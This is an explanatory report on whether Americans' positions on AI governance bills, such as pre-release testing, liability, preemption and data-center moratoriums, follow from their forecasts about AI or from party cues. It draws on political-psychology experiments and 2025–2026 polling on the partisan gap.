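# How Political Commitments Shape Positions on AI Governance

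## What people disagree about in AI governance, and two explanations of why

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Companies, voters and politicians disagree about how strict it should be. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but it also covers the chatbots that teenagers talk to and the data centers where models run. One common explanation is that people expect different things of AI and want rules that fit those expectations. Another is that they side with their party. Most of the research comes from the United States, so a newcomer mainly needs to know the American debate.

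Democrats take control of the US Congress from Republicans in January 2027. Under Republican leadership, lawmakers mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). President Trump can still veto any bill the Democrats pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes the possibility of a veto as a chance for light rules that address core concerns and leave innovation alone.

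### The policy choices in dispute

Under pre-release testing, examiners would check a new model before customers get it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make this mandatory for models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, but the bill sets no score that a model must reach. Trump prefers a voluntary version. His June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites companies to show the government models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before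 they share them with other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no power to require a license.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, proposed by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, so that injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning. The bill relies on the prospect of a lawsuit to make companies careful, rather than prescribing steps they must take during development.

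Proposals for a single federal agency to write and enforce AI rules differ greatly in size. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new cabinet department. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes a much smaller change, one new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department who would receive reports of serious incidents and license private organizations to check the largest developers. Other lawmakers would rather give existing agencies more resources.

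Preemption means a federal law or order that blocks states from making their own AI rules. It matters because some states, including California, already have such rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the state's law requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. In December 2025, Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order that directs the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold broadband funding from some states. Its stated reasons are that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups and that the country is in a race with its adversaries. The order also calls for Congress to pass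 a law overriding conflicting state rules, with exceptions for several kinds, including child safety protections.

Supporters of strict federal rules disagree about whether those rules should preempt state law, and many bills address both issues together. The FRONTIER Act would impose audits and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and would also stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a rival outline that would make federal safety requirements "a floor – not a ceiling" and let states go further. Someone who wants frontier models audited could reasonably vote for one of these and against the other, so "for or against regulation" is a rather poor summary of people's positions.

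Limits on data centers would restrain AI by restricting the buildings and electricity it needs. The bill described in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) would halt the construction and expansion of data centers until Congress passes wider safeguards for workers, civil rights, utility prices and the environment. Local governments and voters can also block particular sites.

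The most far-reaching proposals would slow or pause development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently forbid AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause work on advanced models until the department it would create has rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an individual model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

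### Who takes part

Trump leads the Republican side of the debate. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) sums up his doctrine as building faster, regulating less and beating China. House Speaker Mike Johnson has rejected an emergency moratorium and proposes a summit with the heads of the leading AI companies. But Republicans disagree among themselves, and two wings of the right come up repeatedly in disputes over AI.

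One wing of the American right is allied with technology investors. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, calls this wing the Tech Right. Its members believe that regulation protects big incumbents and helps China, and they want one federal law to replace the states' rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, says that companies worried about the pace of progress should slow themselves down and leave their competitors alone. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the wing's main campaign network, Leading the Future.

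The populist right distrusts large technology companies and is more willing to use government against them. Sen. Josh Hawley, its best-known senator on AI, argues for compulsory testing on the grounds that the risks of Big Tech's products "continue to grow unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Many voters on this wing also oppose data centers near their homes, so they side with left-wing populists against the investors in their own party.

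Democrats agree that AI is urgent but have no common plan. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between members who want to bargain with Republicans and members who want sweeping regulation. Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, is among those who want the most sweeping regulation, along with Casar and Ocasio-Cortez. Amy Klobuchar has worked with the Republican John Thune on a modest plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

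AI companies are also divided. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both called for more government oversight, which puts them at odds with Trump. But Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that favors binding safety rules, according to Gage, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to an opposing group, Leading the Future. Some employees go much further than their employers and back the Sanders–Casar ban.

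Safety groups focus on the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants the government itself to check frontier developers until a trustworthy market of private auditors exists, and would accept only narrow, conditional preemption. Safety groups often work with AI companies that share their fears, and their critics fault them for it.

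Civil rights and labor groups start from harms that AI can already cause: surveillance, lost jobs, and software that treats applicants worse because of their race or sex. Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" addresses the last of these, and Trump's December 2025 order singles it out for criticism. Labor unions and consumer advocates were also part of the backlash in June against a draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill paired audits of the leading labs with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also objected, but because it thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

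### Two explanations

A scenario describes how AI might develop and what would follow. According to the scenario account, people reach a policy position by judging which scenarios are likely and what rules would help in them.

A hospital pharmacist might support the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill because she expects that within a few years AI models will find security holes in hospital computers faster than the staff can close them. She thinks government testers would catch some of the dangerous models in time, and that this would be worth a short delay. She would drop her support if she came to believe that AI progress was stalling or that the Energy Department's testers could not recognize a dangerous model. A neighbor who also judges the bill by its likely effects might oppose it because he expects China to overtake the United States if American AI development slows.

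The partisan account holds that people take the AI policy position that fits their partisan commitment and find reasons for it afterwards. A partisan commitment is a prior attachment to a party or to its ideology and leaders. Imagine Paul, who has voted Republican for thirty years and trusts Trump. He hears the president dismiss AI warnings as talk of "things that won't happen," and he opposes the testing bill when it comes up. When his daughter asks why, he says that testing would slow American companies and help China. He believes this, but he opposed the bill before he thought of China. If Trump had praised the bill, Paul would have supported it and found the safety arguments sensible. Paul took Trump's remark as a party cue, a signal that a party or its leader supports or opposes a policy. Hawley's name on the bill is also a party cue, in this case to support it, but Paul may not know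 about it. A loyal Democrat can follow party cues in the same way and end up supporting the bill.

Paul's approach can be as reasonable as Ruth's. Hardly anyone has time to study what 10²⁶ operations can produce, and a party that has matched a voter's values on other questions is a sensible adviser on this one. Ruth may be reasoning carefully from a bad forecast.

Both explanations probably apply to most people. Party can influence which forecasts a person believes, and a strong enough forecast can pull someone away from their party. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said in September 2026 that a warning from Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development." If he meant it, his case supports the scenario account. But he could also have said it to win votes, since, as Basu points out, he was running in a swing state while public unease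 about AI was growing.

Beliefs about government are even harder to assign to one account. Mehlman and Perault (2024) argued in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* that AI was dividing people who trust government to write good rules from people who fear its rules would protect established companies, and that this division cut across left and right. (Perault runs AI policy at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, which has a stake in the dispute.) The scenario account covers judgments about which rules would work, but distrust of government is also an old part of conservative ideology, so the partisan account could also explain it.

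Material interests and moral values can also explain people's positions, whatever their party or their forecasts about AI. An investor in AI start-ups loses money if rules delay their products, and a family near a data center may face a higher electric bill. Sacks's allies also accuse the big AI companies of self-interest, regarding their safety warnings as a ploy to obtain favorable regulation. Parents' groups and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation endorsed the Durbin–Hawley liability bill. A parent can believe on moral grounds that a company should answer for a chatbot that harmed a child, without having any view on superintelligence.

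### How researchers try to tell them apart

A poll can show how much Democrats and Republicans differ over an AI testing bill, and repeated polls can track that difference over time. But a poll alone cannot show why they differ, because members of the two parties also differ in age, religion, news sources and much else. Surveys of AI experts or state legislators have the same strength and weakness.

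A randomized experiment gives better evidence about causes. Researchers might describe the testing bill to two groups in identical words, but tell only one group that Trump supports it. Because people are assigned at random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from Trump's name. To test the scenario account, researchers would vary the forecast and leave the name out. However, a few minutes with a questionnaire are a poor substitute for months of news, argument and campaigning.

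A case study closely follows a decision with real stakes, recording who said what, when, and under what pressure. But many causes act at once, and nobody can rerun the event without one of them. For example, Gage reports that in the 2026 midterms, every candidate whom two left-populist groups opposed over AI in the general election lost. She warns, however, that most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats won more than 40 Republican-held House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from the national swing toward Democrats.

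### Why the answer matters

If the scenario account is mostly right, new evidence about AI should change policy. A serious accident should make people in both parties more willing to regulate, and years without one should make them less willing. Don Beyer, a Democratic sponsor of the outline that Jacobs released, seems to be counting on this kind of response when he cites recent AI incidents and experts' warnings as grounds for quick action. If the partisan account is mostly right, party leaders will interpret the accident for their supporters, who may then draw opposite lessons from it. Campaigners would then do better to focus on persuading the leaders.

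The answer also affects which groups can form a coalition, working together for a policy whether or not they share reasons for it. Jacobs, a California Democrat, backs the outline because AI companies now write their own rules. Her Republican partner, Celeste Maloy of Utah, likes that it gives those companies clear rules and leaves her state room to set its own safeguards. It is harder to say whether Maloy's Republican voters would stay with her if Trump attacked the bill, and the two accounts imply different answers.

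## Theory: what each explanation predicts and why they are hard to tell apart

Whether Maloy's voters would stay with her depends on why they liked the outline. If, as the scenario account holds, they judged what AI might do and what the outline would do about it, an attack from Trump should matter only if they learn something new from it about either. If they were following a party cue, a stronger cue could turn them against the outline. Researchers studied both kinds of behavior long before the current fights over AI, mostly by asking about welfare, guns and climate change, and most predictions about AI come from that work.

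### The scenario account as a calculation

A person who judges a rule by its effects is making something like an insurance decision. The rule is worth having if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the harm occurs if nobody adopts the rule, r is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the cost of the rule. C covers what companies spend on compliance and what everyone loses when useful products arrive late.

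Suppose, using made-up figures, that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals and banks would do $1,000 billion of damage and that a testing law would cost $4 billion. Ruth, the hospital pharmacist who supports the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, thinks government testers would prevent a fifth of the damage, so her r is 0.2. For her, the law is worth having if p × 0.2 × 1,000 is more than 4, which means the probability of the attack, p, must be above 2%. Her brother Tom has watched several government computer projects fail. He thinks the testers would prevent a twentieth of the damage, so his r is 0.05 and he needs a p above 8%.

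Now suppose that Ruth and Tom both put the chance of the attack at 5%. Ruth calculates that the law, which costs $4 billion, would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, so she supports it. Tom calculates that it would prevent an expected loss of only $2.5 billion, so he opposes it. They disagree about the law even though they agree about the future of AI and have both done the sum correctly.

If Ruth is a Democrat and Tom a Republican, a pollster will record a partisan gap. Conservatives have long distrusted government, so r may well be lower on average among Republicans. A gap that arises this way involves no bias about AI. Tom could be wrong about the testers, and he may have picked up some of his distrust from his party, but that distrust came from outside the AI debate and he applied it consistently. The advocacy coalition framework, a theory about long-lived alliances in policy disputes,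 treats such basic beliefs about government as very slow to change.

Some people's r depends on who is in office. If a voter trusts her own party's appointees and expects the other party's to be incompetent, her r could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 when her party loses an election. Her threshold would then rise from 2% to 8%, even though she had learned nothing about AI.

Positions also depend on r and L. Some opponents of regulation would put r below zero, because they think American rules would hand the lead to Chinese developers who take fewer precautions. No value of p can justify a rule that makes the harm more likely. People who fear human extinction may use an L so large that p hardly matters. If L is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, even Tom needs a p of only 0.008%. Two people who use an L that large could disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, but the answer wouldn't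 change either one's vote.

Few voters make this calculation, and the formula leaves out rights and fairness. It also treats a small, certain cost and an enormous, unlikely loss as interchangeable, which many people would reject. But the formula gives the scenario account some definite predictions. Support for a rule should rise with p, r and L and fall with C. Support should also depend on what the bill does, so a law that lets officials suspend a dangerous model should appeal to different people from a law that only requires a report. An endorser's name should matter only as a clue to one of the four quantities. And p should not depend on C, since the danger of an AI model is unrelated to how much anyone dislikes the remedy.

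### Following the party's position

On the partisan account, people settle on a position before they weigh a policy's benefits and harms, if they weigh them at all. The simplest mechanism is the party cue. Cohen tested it in *Party Over Policy* (2003) on 48 liberal and 31 conservative American college students with strong views about welfare. Each student read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real program, offering almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The other was harsher than any real one, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. Some students also read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and others read the reverse.

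The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Liberals gave an average of 5.46 to plans that Democrats supported and 3.15 to plans that Republicans supported. Conservatives gave averages of 2.69 and 5.49, respectively. Once the students knew the parties' positions, neither group showed its usual preference between generous and harsh plans. Liberals rated the harsh plan with Democratic backing at 5.70 and the generous plan with Republican backing at 3.75.

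The students could tell the plans apart without party endorsements. In a second study, liberals who saw no endorsement rated the generous plan at 4.75 and the harsh one at 3.31. With endorsements, liberals rated the harsh plan higher, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

In a third study, with conservatives, Cohen tested whether students who saw a party label simply stopped reading. Those who saw endorsements said they had read just as closely as those who didn't, and both groups recalled about ten details of the plans. In a fourth study, Cohen traced the effect to students' assumptions about the plan's factual qualities and moral meaning. In Cohen's example, a Republican who hears that his party supports a job training program will picture it teaching useful skills and be less inclined to think of it as giving money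 away.

The students mostly denied that their party had influenced them. They attributed their positions to the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government. So asking Paul, the loyal Republican, why he opposes the testing bill would not reveal much.

These were small groups of students whom Cohen had chosen for their partisanship, and the newspaper reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan. Cohen ran another version without the quotations, in which 29 liberals read about the generous plan and some were also told that Democrats opposed it. Those who were told rated the plan 4.07 on average, against 5.20 among those given no cue. The drop is large, but 4.07 is about the midpoint of the scale, so on average they did not oppose the plan. Cohen also expected cues to be weaker on subjects like abortion, where people already know what is at stake. Most voters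 have no settled view on a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, so by this reasoning party cues should be stronger on AI policy.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Affect or Ideology*, Fuller, de la Cerda and Rametta (2023) showed about 3,100 American adults three fairly moderate bills, on the minimum wage, the border protection budget and farm subsidies. Each bill was randomly attributed to a Republican group, a Democratic group or a nonpartisan one. Partisans responded to both parties' names, but generally more to the opposing party's. The strongest reactions against the other party's bills came from people who felt much warmer toward their own party than toward the other one. Ideology did not explain the difference. Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman quoted by Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), gave a similar reason for once dismissing climate change: "Al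 Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it." A party's endorsement of an AI bill could therefore reduce support among the other party's supporters even as it increases support among its own.

Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people given clear information about a policy were less likely to let party cues decide their opinions, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. The second result fits fairly well with Cohen's third study, in which the students were already thinking hard.

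If cues work the same way outside experiments, voters should choose a candidate first and adopt the candidate's positions afterwards. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz tested this in his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, which he summarized in YouGov's *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012). He used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. In American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections, he found that voters' earlier policy views rarely changed their vote, or even their approval of a candidate. Voters in these elections usually chose for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopted the candidate's positions.

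Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, re-examined four cases with panel data and concluded that the campaigns had taught people where the parties stood, and that people had then moved to their own party's position. Political scientists had earlier seen these cases as examples of campaigns winning votes by making people care more about a particular issue.

Lenz also gave an example from a single 2012 poll. Among respondents who thought abortion should always be legal, 74% approved of President Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought it should never be legal. The two subjects are unrelated, and the pattern appeared only among the roughly 60% of respondents who knew which party was more in favor of abortion rights. Lenz takes this as proof that people change their opinions to fit their vote. But these respondents may also have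 more consistent values than people who ignore politics, which would link the two opinions without any influence from leaders. The panels are better evidence because they show which opinion came first.

### Reading the evidence to suit one's side

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. It goes further than following a party on a bill, which a voter can do while staying honest about the facts. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why people might reason this way about questions of fact. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but an opinion that offends friends, neighbors or customers can harm that person's relationships or livelihood. It therefore makes sense for that person to believe what the group believes. Kahan and colleagues call this identity-protective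 cognition. They think it is rare and occurs only when a position on a factual question has come to signal loyalty to a group. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

They tested the idea on 1,111 American adults with a small table of made-up results. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream for rashes got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of the users improved, compared with about 84% of the others, so the users did worse, but most people notice the 223 and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime rose or fell in cities that had and had not banned concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column labels for some participants, so that the correct answer favored gun control in some tables and counted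 against it in others.

On the skin cream question, people who were good with numbers did better, and politics made no difference. On the gun question, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Among the more skilled, people whose side the data favored were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer than people whose side it hurt, compared with 25 points among the less skilled. If this pattern held generally, better education about AI would drive the parties further apart.

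The finding about skill has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample. People who were better with numbers were more accurate whether or not they liked the result. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* also failed to reproduce the effect of skill. Both studies did find the more basic bias, that people read a table more accurately when its message suited them, but this bias does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 participants read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every topic. Those topics were bitterly partisan, so an issue can divide the parties without making their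 supporters misread a table about it.

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) named this idea in *Solution Aversion*. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their main experiment on climate change. Participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, and then about a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy. But in an experiment about violent break-ins, people with liberal views on guns also played down how often break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

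In terms of the formula, C has influenced p. Applied to AI, this explanation predicts that a conservative will think dangerous models less likely if he hears that they call for a new federal department than if he hears that they call for private insurance. The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the 33-point difference among Republicans is probably not a reliable guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

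Solution aversion also makes a common kind of evidence hard to interpret. Van Boven and colleagues found that people who believed in climate change were much more likely to support climate policy, whether they were Democrats, independents or Republicans. This fits the scenario account, in which people who see a problem want something done about it. It also fits solution aversion because, as Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge, people who oppose the policies may have talked themselves out of believing in the problem. A poll that finds a link between worry about AI and support for AI rules is ambiguous for the same reason.

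### Which dangers people hear about

Parties also influence opinion by choosing what to talk about. To political scientists, a party "owns" an issue when voters think it handles that issue better than its rivals do. John Petrocik developed the idea in a 1996 study of American presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. He found that candidates emphasized the issues on which their party had the better reputation, and that voters' concerns about particular problems affected their choice even after he controlled for party loyalty and other usual influences.

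Republicans have usually had the better reputation on defense and Democrats on social welfare, and AI affects both. Issue ownership predicts that Republican politicians will mostly present AI as a contest with China and that Democrats will mostly talk about lost jobs and unfair treatment. Politicians in both parties could be telling the truth. A voter who hears every week about China will see delay as dangerous and put a high value on C, while a voter who hears about layoffs will think mainly about L. Each could then do the calculation honestly and arrive at their own party's position.

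This mechanism is hard to refute because politicians also take up whatever is worrying voters at the time. A Republican who campaigns on AI layoffs, for example, may be responding to polls. A politician's choice of subject is also only indirect evidence of how voters think.

### When trust looks like bias

In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a serious objection to much of this research. Researchers often give Democrats and Republicans the same message, see them respond differently, and conclude that some of them are protecting a belief. But people who want only to be accurate still have to decide how far to trust the messenger. If they trust different messengers, they will respond differently to the same message even if none of them wants to reach a particular conclusion.

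Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far this can go. Suppose Ruth and Tom both start by giving some AI disaster a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Then the head of an AI company warns that the danger is real. How much the warning should change their estimates depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by the probability of the warning if it is not.

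Ruth thinks this executive would speak up 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so her likelihood ratio is 4. She multiplies it by her starting odds of 1 to 9 and gets 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Tom thinks, as David Sacks's allies do, that AI companies warn of disaster to get rules that suit them. He would expect the warning just as often whether or not the danger was real, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and he stays at 10%.

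That could be enough to divide them over a bill, even if they agreed about everything else. If a weak rule prevents only 2% of the harm, and L stays at 1,000 and C at 4, the threshold is 20%. Both opposed the rule before the warning, and now Ruth supports it. If a second executive gives an independent warning that she trusts equally, her estimate rises to 64%, while Tom's stays at 10%. If Tom thought executives exaggerated mainly when their products were disappointing, he might use a ratio of 0.5 and drop to about 5%. Two people who both follow Bayes' rule can therefore move further apart as they see the same evidence.

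This may explain some of the research. Cohen's students could reasonably have treated their party's endorsement as information. A liberal who learns that 95% of House Democrats support a harsh welfare plan may suspect that it has some merit the newspaper left out. That inference is a bit of a stretch when the plan offers less than a third of the money, but it isn't irrational. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment may have thought that someone promoting a carbon tax had picked an alarming figure. The dislike that Fuller and colleagues measured is harder to explain as a judgment about policy, but people tend to distrust those they dislike.

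The objection applies less to the experiments that used tables about guns, because participants only had to say what the numbers showed and had no executive to distrust. They might have checked a table more carefully when its result seemed implausible, which would be reasonable. But Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what participants believed beforehand and still found that they were more accurate when the result suited their politics. So some motivated reasoning seems real, though it is probably weaker and less general than the early studies suggested.

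Ruth's trust can also be tested. If she thinks the executive would issue a warning in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones, then the absence of a warning should lower her estimate of the danger from 10% to about 3%. Someone who becomes more worried after every warning but never less worried after silence is not following Bayes' rule. Neither is someone who trusts a company head's warnings but dismisses his reassurances, unless she has some reason to think he is more honest in one case than in the other.

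This doesn't explain where the trust came from. Tom may distrust AI executives because he has seen how they lobby, in which case his likelihood ratio is a judgment about the world. But if he distrusts them because Sacks does, he got the ratio from his party, even though he may reason correctly from it afterwards.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

An experimenter can change the endorser and keep the policy fixed, as Cohen did and as researchers have since done with AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill suits this design because it has a sponsor from each party. Researchers could truthfully tell one group that a Republican senator introduced it and another that a Democratic senator did. The pure scenario account predicts little difference between the groups unless the names tell people something about the bill. To check whether they do, the researchers should also ask participants to estimate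 p, r and C. If Hawley's name makes Republicans more confident that the testers will be competent, trust explains some of the effect. If his name changes their support but none of their estimates, the effect looks much more like plain loyalty.

Experimenters also have to separate the effect of a politician's position from the effect of the politician's arguments, since a constituent may find a legislator's reasons persuasive or may simply adopt the position. *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, by Kuipers, makes this distinction in describing research by Daniel Butler and David Broockman, in which state legislators sent their constituents letters with randomly varied contents. Constituents often moved toward the legislator's position even when the letter gave little justification for it. That favors the partisan account, although such deference can be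 reasonable.

The reverse experiment changes the scenario and keeps the endorser fixed, and researchers have also tried this with AI. Its results are hard to interpret without knowing people's thresholds. Suppose a convincing report raises Ruth's and Tom's estimates of the hospital attack from 5% to 15%. Ruth's threshold was 2%, so she already supported the testing law and has no reason to change. Tom's was 8%, so he should switch. A study that found no change among people like Ruth would not be evidence against the scenario account. The account would be in doubt if people like Tom accepted the new forecast, crossed their own threshold and still opposed the law for some other reason.

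Real events sometimes change the endorser too. According to LSE (2020), Republicans supported free trade for years, then quickly turned against it during the 2016 campaign, when Trump attacked trade agreements. It seems unlikely that so many people independently revised their economic views in the same few months. But Trump also made arguments, which may have persuaded some Republicans, and some people who already disliked trade deals may have started calling themselves Republicans.

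Following the same voters over time gets around the problem of people changing parties. New Zealand held a referendum on its national flag after the prime minister, John Key, took up the cause of changing it, and the question soon became partisan. Nicole Satherley and colleagues tracked voters' attitudes and found that existing views moved toward the position of each voter's party, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters' Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions* reports. A flag is a useful case because people can decide whether they like it without a forecast. But the stakes are low, and people might defend their own income more stubbornly. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, studied two Finnish reforms that cut welfare and found that voters' preferences also shifted when the party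 they preferred had started the reform.

A leader's change of mind is a cleaner test than a change of government. A new president brings in different people to run the agencies, which may give a voter good reason to revise r. If Republicans became keener on AI testing under a Republican president and Democrats less keen, both accounts could explain it. When a leader reverses position in the middle of a term, the same officials stay in place. If supporters also change their position, and nothing has happened in the meantime to change the forecast, the partisan account explains the shift better.

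The remaining approach is to interview the same people repeatedly and see which belief changes first. In Lenz's panels, people's policy views mostly followed their choice of candidate. But *The policy basis of group sentiments* cites panel research in which people's views on culture-war issues changed which party they identified with. A voter who cares enough about AI might likewise leave a party over it.

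A panel study of attitudes to AI would need to record each person's party, policy views, forecast, trust in regulators and knowledge of where their party stands. On the scenario account, a person's forecast or trust changes first and support for rules follows. On the partisan account, the person learns the party's position, support changes, and the forecast changes later to match. In a mixed case, someone hears a trusted party leader describe the danger, revises the forecast and only then changes position. The interviews would have to be close together, because a yearly survey could not show the order of changes that all happened in the same week.

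## Opinion polls: how far the parties differ and how the gap has moved

Polls on AI can show the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on a question, and how it has changed over the past few years. Most of these polls survey different people each time, so they can't show which of a voter's beliefs changed first.

About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, according to polls by organizations with quite different political leanings. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Rasmussen Reports, which leans right and pays for its own polls, asked 1,074 likely voters in September 2026 to choose between government regulation and leaving AI to the free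 market, and 64% chose regulation (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 66% in October 2026, up six points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive project that also advises on political messages, so it has a stake in the result, but its figure is close to the other two.

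Republican majorities are smaller than Democratic ones. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, a gap of 24 points. Navigator found 74% and 61%, a gap of 13 points. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules, a gap of 19 points, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Wording probably explains part of the variation in the gap. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far, when a Republican was president. Annenberg also counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, which not every pollster does.

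### Where the gap is small

The gap between the parties varies much more on narrower questions, and the polls vary much more in quality. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center, which recruits people by randomly sampling home addresses. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, which also uses a panel that gives a cross-section of the population a known chance of selection.

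The most detailed questions about safety rules come from a survey with a weaker sample. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters who had signed up for online survey panels. The institute (AIPI) campaigns for government action on the dangers of advanced AI, so it has an obvious interest in finding that both parties want such action. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of another 1,007 likely voters, also used online panels. The table adds a question from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a September poll for *The Economist*. A plus sign means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

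| Answer | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the construction of data centers | 商傳媒, Oct. 2026 | 69% | 43% | +26 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, Sept. 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, Sept. 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, Sept. 2026 | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| Powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | +5 |
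| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Require safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Government should test for national security risks | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 56% | 65% | −9 |
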